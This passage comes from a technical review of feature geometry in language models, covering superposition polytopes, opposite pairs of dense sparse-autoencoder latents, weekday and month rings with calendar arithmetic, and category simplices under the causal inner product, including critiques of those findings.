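where $L_0$ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

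However, the loss is weak evidence about geometry, because wider models in these families are usually deeper as well, and the extra layers also improve prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the loss from processing in the layers should fall at a similar rate, but they don't measure that loss separately. Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support an empirical connection but consider the mechanism unproven.

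The overlaps are more direct evidence, but their average is almost no help in determining shape. For 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.000224, and random directions give 0.000244. If every token vector had an exact opposite and the pairs were otherwise placed at random, the mean would be 0.000264. These values are too close to tell apart on a noisy plot. The calculation also used absolute cosines, which are the same for opposite vectors as for identical ones. The measurement does rule out a typical overlap that stays the same as models get wider.

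Signed overlaps would be more informative. In the toy polytopes, most of the overlap between features that share dimensions is negative, but Liu and colleagues expect a small positive sum in language models, because several tokens can follow the same text. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", so training should draw their vectors together. Liu and colleagues use the positive sum in a derivation and did not measure it.

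### The missing search for polytopes

No published study appears to search an SAE dictionary or an unembedding matrix for digons, triangles or clustered dimensionalities, although a brief literature search can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues' survey lists polytopes only among the geometries of toy models, and for language models it cites curves and features that span several dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues designed a tool for such a search that works on any weight matrix. It calculates what share of each feature's squared length falls under each stretching factor of the frame operator, so digons made of length-1 directions would show up at 2 and triangles at 3/2. They applied it to the toy model. A simpler test would be to plot the signed cosines between all pairs of features in a dictionary and look for peaks at −1, −0.5 and −0.33.

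*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked for other kinds of structure in SAE dictionaries at three spatial scales, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* clustered SAE directions to find features that need more than one dimension. Methods that group directions that point nearly the same way would put the corners of a digon or a triangle into different groups, so the lack of reported polytopes is only weak evidence that there are none.

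### Opposite pairs in SAE dictionaries

The closest thing to a search for digons is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), a study of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and on GPT-2. Most SAE entries are active on few tokens, but the study examined dense entries, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers had wondered whether these entries were a by-product of training.

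For every pair of entries, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between the encoder vectors (rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$) by the cosine between the decoder vectors (columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$). An entry's antipodality score is its highest product with any other entry. Two exactly opposite entries score 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but they checked for these and found none.

Most dense entries scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The score rose strongly with how often an entry was active. The same pattern appeared in both models, in several layers and in two types of SAE.

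These pairs look like digons, but they are active far too often to be the digons of uniform superposition. If two independent features were each active on 40% of tokens, they would occur together on 16% of tokens and partly or wholly cancel each time. Frequent features can have opposite directions without this interference only if they exclude each other. It is more natural to read each pair, as Sun and colleagues do, as two SAE entries that represent one line in activation space. The coefficients in these SAEs can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around a typical value needs one entry for each direction.

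Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived when an idealised SAE encoding a single number uses two opposite entries instead of one. When the sparsity penalty is small, the SAE's bias settles at the median of the data, and the entries encode deviations from it. If the number is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is also the minimum, so one entry pointing upwards is enough. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the median, and the best SAE has two entries pointing in opposite directions. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every token would produce one entry for values above 0.5 and another for values below it, even though the model stores only one quantity.

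This also explains why each dense entry is active on at most half of the tokens, since half the data lie on each side of the median. Dorrell adds that the pairs disappear with an activation function that allows negative coefficients, as expected if each pair represents one axis. His derivation covers a simplified SAE with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, but Sun and colleagues used SAEs with other sparsity rules.

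Some of the pairs represent quantities that vary along a scale, such as position and uncertainty, which also suggests that each of these pairs is a single axis. Sun and colleagues found dense entries whose directions track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. One opposite pair near the end of Gemma 2 2B tracks the model's output entropy, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is, and removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy.

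Other pairs acted as two ends of one direction, but the meaning of each end seemed to change from one text to the next. The two entries of a pair responded to facts about a casino and a search for a buyer in one text, and to healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such directions and had a second language model judge which end the resulting text resembled. For two of the pairs, about 77% and 82% of the changes in this judgement went the intended way. The second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the result with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The two features in a digon should have fixed meanings. Sun and colleagues can't rule out an abstract property that is the same in every text but hard to describe.

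They also tested whether SAE training itself creates the dense entries. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no dense entries appeared, whereas many still appeared when they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary entries. The dense entries' directions therefore reflect something in the model, though the test doesn't show whether a direction holds one quantity or two features. They could explain less than half of the dense entries, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rare features.

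A real digon would probably look the same in a dictionary. When two rare features share a line, the value on that line is usually zero, with occasional values on either side, so by Dorrell's argument the best SAE again has two opposite entries. But an SAE may learn only one of them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a toy model that did contain digons. In one case, a single entry lined up with one feature of a digon and was active whenever that feature was. Its cosine with the opposite feature was −0.9997, but it was never active for that feature. The number of dictionary entries on a line therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model has one quantity or two features there.

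The frequency pattern is some evidence against digons. In the toy model with uniform features, digons hold features that are rarely active, so they should appear as opposite pairs of rarely active entries. But Sun and colleagues found the high scores mainly among the frequent entries. This evidence is limited because the SAEs may have missed one member of each digon, and the score can't detect other shapes. For example, the corners of a triangle would score 0.25, the same as two entries whose vectors have cosines of +0.5.

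The evidence from real models mostly concerns the amount of interference. The overlaps between token vectors shrink with width about as the toy model predicts, but random directions would also produce that trend. The only evidence on exact shapes is an indirect result about digons. Triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons remain untested.

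## Days and months: points arranged in a circle

Digons, triangles and pentagons are arrangements of one-dimensional features, each with a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT asked whether every feature in a language model is of this kind. They defined what it means for a feature to need several dimensions at once, searched for such features in two models, and found days of the week and months of the year lying on rings in calendar order. Later studies have examined what models do with these rings and whether anything lies between one day and the next.

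### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature that assigns two numbers takes up a plane, but it may still be a combination of two separate one-number features. A town's position, for example, consists of a latitude and a longitude, which one can treat separately.

Their definition therefore asks whether some rotation and shift of the axes splits the numbers into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that have little to do with each other. This can happen in two ways. The feature is separable if the groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a mixture if

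$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

which means that on a share $w$ of the inputs $b$ is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs never fall in that region. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed and only one axis in use at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

By this definition, the polygons of the 2022 toy model are reducible. When features are rare, almost every input that activates a pentagon's plane activates only one of its five features, so the activations lie on five rays. If we rotate the axes so that one ray lies along $a$, then $b$ is zero for a fifth of the inputs. The pentagon is therefore a mixture of five one-dimensional features, even though it spans a plane.

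Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score a two-dimensional cloud of points in two ways. For the separability index, they rotate the cloud through 1,000 angles, estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and take the lowest value. Mutual information is zero when knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other, so despite the index's name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that a narrow straight band can contain. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

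### The search and the rings it found

The search starts from an SAE. Two dictionary directions can span a plane, but reconstructing a point on a ring would then usually require both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues reasoned that a large SAE would instead learn many directions spread around the ring and use only a few for each point. Neighbouring directions would have high cosine similarity, so a clustering method would group them. An SAE with ten dictionary directions, trained on a synthetic circle, did spread them around the circle.

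They grouped each model's dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's entries alone and examined the result with PCA and the two scores.

About 25,000 SAE entries from layer 7 of GPT-2 small were divided into 1,000 clusters, and about 500 of the clusters were inspected by eye. Three showed clear rings: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. When the clusters were ranked by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th, so the scores can help find rings but can't reliably identify them on their own. The years also show that a concept can form a ring without being cyclic, since 1999 does not lead back to 1900.

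They trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, which left roughly 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found rings for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. It would certainly have missed the toy model's shapes, since even neighbours in a pentagon have a cosine of only 0.31, which is below the cut-off.

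Mistral's rings also held other words. Tokens about the weekend lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

### How the ring differs from a toy polygon

A ring of seven days looks like a regular heptagon and resembles the regular pentagon that the toy model predicts. One difference is that the days are in calendar order. Seven labels can go around a ring in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and twelve labels in almost 20 million. When features are independent, equally important and equally sparse, every order has the same loss, so the toy model would put the days in calendar order about once in 360 attempts. The order probably comes from text, where calendar words occur together in a cyclic pattern, and Prieto and colleagues obtained month rings from an autoencoder trained on real co-occurrences.

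The second difference is that the corners of a toy polygon surround the origin, while the ring of day vectors is shifted away from it. The shift comes from whatever the model represents about all seven days, such as being a day at all. A PCA plot does not show this shift, because PCA subtracts the average of the points before it looks for directions of spread.

Engels and colleagues saw a sign of this in their clusters. The ring usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked the feature's intensity. The ring's radius grew with the intensity, so they suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone.

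The offset changes the geometry of superposition completely. Suppose each day's vector is the sum of a shared vector and a vector in the plane of the ring, at right angles to each other. If the shared vector holds a fraction $s$ of the squared length, two days separated by an angle $\theta$ on the ring have the cosine

$$s + (1-s)\cos\theta.$$

| Days apart | Angle on the ring | Cosine if the ring is centred on the origin | Cosine if the shared part holds 80% |
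|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 103° | −0.22 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.62 |

The 80% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but every pair of days has a positive cosine whenever the shared part holds more than about 47% of the squared length. For months, a centred ring would consist of six digons, with January opposite July. With an 80% offset, the cosine is 0.6 between January and July and 0.97 between January and February.

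The toy model's loss would be much higher for the offset ring than for the centred heptagon. For one day, the squared positive overlaps with the other six sum to 0.78 on the centred heptagon and 3.6 on the offset ring. A bias cannot fix this, because cancelling a neighbour's reading of 0.92 would also remove more than nine-tenths of the day's own reading. Independent features would never form an offset ring, because its seven vectors occupy three dimensions, and the toy model arranges seven features in three dimensions as a pentagonal bipyramid around the origin.

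The closest toy result is the hexagon of three correlated pairs, where features that occur together also ended up with a positive overlap.

### Calendar arithmetic

An ordered ring could be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Offsets of one to seven days give 49 weekday prompts, and offsets of one to twelve months give 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the valid answers.

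| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 (59%) | 143 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 (63%) | 125 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 (16%) | 10 (7%) |
| Random guessing | 7 (14%) | 12 (8%) |

GPT-2 has the rings but does no better than chance at the arithmetic, so having a ring is not enough to do it. Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 were exactly one month too early. We would expect such errors if neighbouring months have similar vectors, but a counting mistake would produce them too.

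Engels and colleagues then reduced the activation at the day's token to its first five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the days' positions on a circle. While the model processed a prompt about Monday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's position on the circle. They replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the position on the circle could carry information about the day.

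In the early layers, this moved the answer nearly as far as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually did better than replacing all five principal components. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt and predicts the answer from that token.

The plane they found by clustering SAE directions in layer 8 of Mistral worked too. They measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The SAE plane gave −2.01 on average and the fitted circle −2.58. When they moved both planes to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03, which is no effect. This is evidence against the suspicion that the fitting procedure creates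 the rings.

These experiments establish that the model reads the day from the ring, but not that it adds by moving around the ring. That is a natural guess, since small networks trained only on modular addition compute with circles. After subtracting what the two inputs explained, Engels and colleagues also found a ring for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, which they took as a hint of such an algorithm.

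### Adding in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the guess on Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found that the model uses a different method. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February.

The errors suggest that the model does not simply rotate around the circle. If it did, four months after November should be as easy to work out as four months after January. With offsets of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. For weekdays, the corresponding figures were 95% and 65%.

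To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues trained a procedure to find a small subspace holding one piece of information. If a subspace holds the month, copying its contents from one prompt into another should change the answer as if the second prompt had named the first one's month. Just before layer 18's neurons, they could swap the month (or the day or hour) and the offset separately at the last token. Just after these neurons, they could swap the result.

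They also found the calendar ring throughout the layers at the token that names the day or month. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared. The ring there therefore represents an answer the model has already computed.

The most direct evidence comes from copying between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" at layer 18 into prompts about months tended to make the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such transfers gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was about as high as the model's normal accuracy. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months gave the expected number, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time, and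 never made the model output a month. The copied information also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September.

For prompts the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer revealed the right sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons write to planes in which numbers go around a circle with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not the periods of 7 and 12 that a calendar would need.

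The study covers one model and only forward addition, so a question like "what month is four months before July?" might involve another mechanism. For weekdays, the copying experiments worked best when Monday counted as 5, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not examine how the model converts a sum into a month.

Their finding is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which changed the ring at the token that names the day, before any addition. A model that looks up a day's number from its position on the ring would respond in the same way as one that adds by rotation. The ring in layer 25 of Mistral is also compatible with the finding, because it could represent the finished answer, though nobody has shown that Mistral adds in base 10 too.

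### A continuous ring or seven separate states

Engels and colleagues also tested whether points between two days on the circle are meaningful. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the days. The early phrases shifted towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week.

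Steering results seemed to support this. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages for the days, and another through the twelve for the months. Such a curve is a representation manifold, whose points are meant to stand for the values of one concept.

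They did the same for the model's output probabilities. These also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to the correct day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, at 0.89 and 0.53.

On a flat ring with twelve evenly spaced points, straight-line distances and distances around the ring have a correlation of about 0.97, so replacing one with the other should hardly matter. Because the gap for months is large, the curve at layer 28 cannot be a regular flat circle, even though its PCA plot shows a closed loop. It probably bends through additional dimensions.

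Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation with points along the curve, moving from one day to another in 50 steps. The probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved in a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between nonadjacent days, and at times unrelated tokens gained more probability than any single day. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. For days, the total deviation was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

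This result is partly built in. The curve passes through the averages for the days in calendar order, so moving along it from Monday to Wednesday means passing Tuesday. In a second test, which is less open to this objection, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth path of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the fitted curve. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. Still, smooth changes in the output do not show that the model ever uses the points in between.

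Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week. They fitted the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but mostly changed the activation in layer 2, at the day's token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." With nearly all of the network's layers still to follow, equal steps along the curve no longer had equal effects. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase.

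Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, or how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation near the end of the model. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring, forming the spokes in the paper's title. Earlier work had found that models tend to be insensitive around activations that occur naturally, so the pattern suggests that activations at the days occur naturally and those on the arcs between them do not.

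The size of the effect depends on the measure. For changes along the ring, sensitivity between days was 3.7 times that at the days in Llama and 6.7 times in Mistral, but only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL shows almost no spokes. Some of the pattern reflects changes in the scores of the weekday words, but it remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output. They caution that it isn't yet clear why these insensitive regions arise, or whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of natural activations.

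Late steering explains the apparent conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues' results. When Gupta and colleagues steered at the answer position in layer 28 on the earlier study's arithmetic questions, they got the smooth response too. On the same questions, steering the day's token in layer 2 produced a stepped response. Few layers remain after layer 28, so changes there pass almost directly into the output scores.

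They then looked for natural inputs that fall between the days, and tried time of day because of the result of Engels and colleagues. Using sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday.", they confirmed that early hours move the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, midnight would be half that gap, or 22 to 30 degrees, from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

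Llama represents the hour in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the days. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A change of the same size along the perpendicular direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the arcs between days either. Their activations stayed near the spokes of the two days and moved inwards as the days became equally likely, with the average distance from the centre falling by 21% to 27%. The two groups separated cleanly only for days at least two apart, so the evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, where a continuous ring would matter most.

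For natural text, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens that end in a weekday, used some to fit the plane, and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first the activations seemed to fill the arcs between days. Those for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter dropped to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had shifted the activations for all seven days together, so the ring's offset from the origin varies with context.

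This test includes only the names of the days. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found weekend tokens between Saturday and Sunday, which shows that another word can lie on the arc between two days. But a word for both days is another discrete state rather than a moment in time between them.

The result bears on the original claim that the days form an irreducible feature. If the days are seven exact points, a straight line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, so the weekday ring is a mixture under the strict definition. Seven spokes are also a mixture, for the same reason as the toy pentagon's five rays. The case for calling the ring a single two-dimensional feature therefore depends on what lies between the days, where the evidence is mostly negative. There is much stronger evidence that the days follow calendar order, which appears in several models and with several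 methods, and that models read the day from its position. But both findings are equally consistent with seven separate directions that correlations in text have placed side by side. Gupta and colleagues did not test months, and they note that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to look discrete.

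## Categories and subcategories: simplices and orthogonal differences

The ring of weekdays lies away from the origin because the vectors for the seven days share a part that represents being a day. Vectors in other categories should also share a part, since dogs, eagles and trout are all animals. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represent the category "animal" as a vector and predict that subcategories such as "mammal" and "bird" differ from it only in directions orthogonal to it. The subcategories then form the corners of a simplex. However, critics have found much of this geometry in invented categories too.

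### Measuring angles between words

The theory covers only the model's last step. Let $\lambda$ be the final activation vector and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of token $y$. The model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activation, the odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ change by the factor

$$\exp\big(v \cdot (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))\big),$$

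whatever the preceding text was.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it names can. In earlier work, three of them proposed the causal inner product, under which the directions of such concepts are orthogonal. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

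Whitening subtracts the average token vector and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Suppose token vectors in a plane spread three times as far along the first coordinate as along the second. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, giving the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The researchers rescale the activation vectors the opposite way, so the model's probabilities stay the same. But as the example shows, whitening can greatly change the angle between two token vectors. The theory's claims about right angles apply in the whitened space. When Park and colleagues centred the token vectors of Google's Gemma 2B without rescaling them, the predicted right angles did not appear.

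### A vector for each category

Adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely as a group, without favouring one animal over another or affecting separable concepts such as the language of the text. If "cat" had a larger dot product with the vector than "dog", adding the vector would also shift the odds from dogs to cats. Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, some number $b$. All other tokens must also share a single value of their own, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero.

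Park and colleagues expect training to produce such vectors only approximately, with dot products that scatter around $b$ and zero by amounts that are small compared to $b$.

A direction on its own has no natural length, so they define one: the squared length of the vector equals $b$. Category vectors can then be added and subtracted. Writing $\ell_w$ for the vector of category $w$, the central theorem is

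$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The difference $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ raises mammals relative to other animals and leaves non-animals unchanged, so it represents the choice of mammals among animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect that choice, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the causal inner product. By the same reasoning, the animal vector is orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$, the contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds, and each step down a chain such as organism, animal, mammal is orthogonal to the step before it. These results assume that the exact vectors exist.

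An invented example in three dimensions satisfies the definition:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0, 0), \quad \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (2, 2, 0), \quad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, 0, 1).$$

The differences mammal − animal = (0, 2, 0), bird − animal = (0, 0, 1), and bird − mammal = (0, −2, 1) are all orthogonal to the animal vector, (2, 0, 0). The category vectors themselves are far from orthogonal. Animal has a cosine of 0.71 with mammal and 0.89 with bird. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.63 because both contain the animal vector.

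The token vectors dog = (2, 2, −4), eagle = (2, −2, 1) and oak = (0, 0, 0) fit these categories. Their dot products with the category vectors are as follows.

| Token | Animal | Mammal | Bird | Mammal minus animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Eagle | 4 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 4, 8 and 5 are the squared lengths of the three category vectors, as the definition requires. Adding the animal vector to the activation makes both "dog" and "eagle" about 55 times more likely relative to "oak" ($e^4 \approx 55$) without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle". Adding the mammal vector minus the animal vector raises the odds of "dog" over "eagle".

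Adding fish introduces a fourth coordinate, with $\ell_{\text{fish}} = (2, 0, 0, 3)$. The tips of the mammal, bird and fish vectors form a triangle with sides of about 2.2, 3.6 and 3.2. Every side has a first coordinate of zero, so the triangle is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues define the polytope of a categorical concept as the convex hull of its members' vectors, which here is this triangle.

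They prove that the hull is a simplex if the categories are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. Suppose there are three categories and their tips lie on one line. Then no movement along that line could raise the probability of the third category without changing the odds between the other two. So the tips can't lie on a line and must form a triangle. The proof doesn't constrain the triangle's side lengths or angles.

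### The category simplex and the toy tetrahedron

The toy tetrahedron surrounds the origin and fits four features into three dimensions. A simplex of four categories needs four dimensions, three for its shape and one for its offset from the origin. In general, any number of mutually exclusive categories needs the same number of dimensions. A token in one category has a nonzero dot product with its own category's vector and zero with all the others, so no category vector can be a weighted sum of the rest. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 mutually exclusive categories could have exact vectors, while its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The exact theory describes a space without superposition, and it can hold only approximately once a model stores more exclusive features than it has dimensions.

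A toy-model tetrahedron would violate the theory, because when one of its features is active, the other three readings are −1/3 instead of the required zero. The toy model's training would not produce the category simplex either, because siblings such as mammal and bird overlap positively, and the toy model's loss penalises positive overlaps between independent features. The next word can't be both a mammal and a bird, but the toy model's result for features that never occur together would not explain this overlap, because it placed such features opposite each other.

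Subtracting the parent's vector makes the two shapes look more alike, but partly because of arithmetic. If a researcher estimates each category's vector as the average of its words' vectors, and the subcategories cover all the parent's words, then the parent's vector is a weighted average of the subcategories' vectors. The subcategories' differences from the parent therefore have a weighted sum of zero, so the simplex surrounds the tip of the parent's vector whatever the words are. Similarly, subtracting the mean in PCA puts any ring of points around the origin.

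The polytopes in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues come from pressure to fit unrelated features into too few dimensions, while the category simplex follows from a requirement that related words respond equally to a shared vector. This difference makes it hard to accept Park and colleagues' suggestion that their work partly explains the toy polytopes.

They also conclude that the directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard for sparse autoencoders to separate, because in this geometry they are strongly aligned. Directions for "animal" and for how "mammal" and "bird" each differ from it would be perpendicular and just as easy to interpret.

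### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "mammal" under "animal". Park and colleagues treated each set as a category containing all the words below it, and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They report the main results for Gemma 2B and say that those for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, are largely similar.

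They estimated each category's vector with a version of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which a category's words have nearly the same value. Averaging the words' vectors instead gave much more scattered results.

To check that the category vectors exist, the researchers estimated each one from 70% of the category's words. They then took the dot product of each remaining word's vector with the estimated vector and divided it by the estimated vector's squared length. The theory predicts a result of 1 for words in the category and 0 for words outside it. The average was near 1 for each category's held-out words and near 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, the average for held-out words was also near 0.

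They also calculated how adding a category contrast changes the odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over pairs.

| Contrast added to the activation | Change for pairs on that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change for pairs on the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
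| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the added vector changes the contrast it should change and leaves the subordinate one almost unchanged, but individual pairs vary. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds between a typical mammal and a typical reptile still shift by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. For comparison, two random tokens in the whitened space differ by about 1.41 along any direction of length 1, because whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. So large groups of animal words score about equally as animals on average, but individual words such as "cat" and "dog" can differ, although this scatter is small compared to the gap between plants and animals.

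This is also a weaker test than steering a running model. The change in the odds doesn't depend on the text, so it can be computed from the token vectors alone. The researchers estimated each category vector from all the words in the category, including those in the table.

Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. The theory predicts 0, and the values were close to 0 for nouns and verbs. Siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, as expected if both contain the animal vector.

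### The objection that any categories would do

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the code of Park and colleagues on two sets of words that should not have this geometry. One set had six emotions, such as joy, sadness and anger, each with a list of related words. The other had five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated words each, the first of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

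*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows plots for both sets that look much like those for animals. The nonsense categories formed simplices and showed the predicted orthogonality, as did animal categories in an untrained model with random token vectors.

The simplices are the easier part to explain. Any $k$ points in general position form a simplex, just as any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points will practically always be in general position. Golechha and colleagues make the related point that the convex hull of a few points has no volume in a space of so many dimensions, so a random vector will almost never fall inside it. By a known theorem, it would take more than $10^{300}$ random categories before a random vector typically fell inside their hull.

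They attribute the orthogonality to whitening. Whitening tends to spread the token vectors out until they are nearly perpendicular, and it can make them exactly perpendicular when there are no more tokens than dimensions. Their example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, with six perpendicular vectors of length 1. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and they name two kinds of blegg, "lant" for *a* and "nant" for *b*. The theorems hold for these categories even though the words are meaningless.

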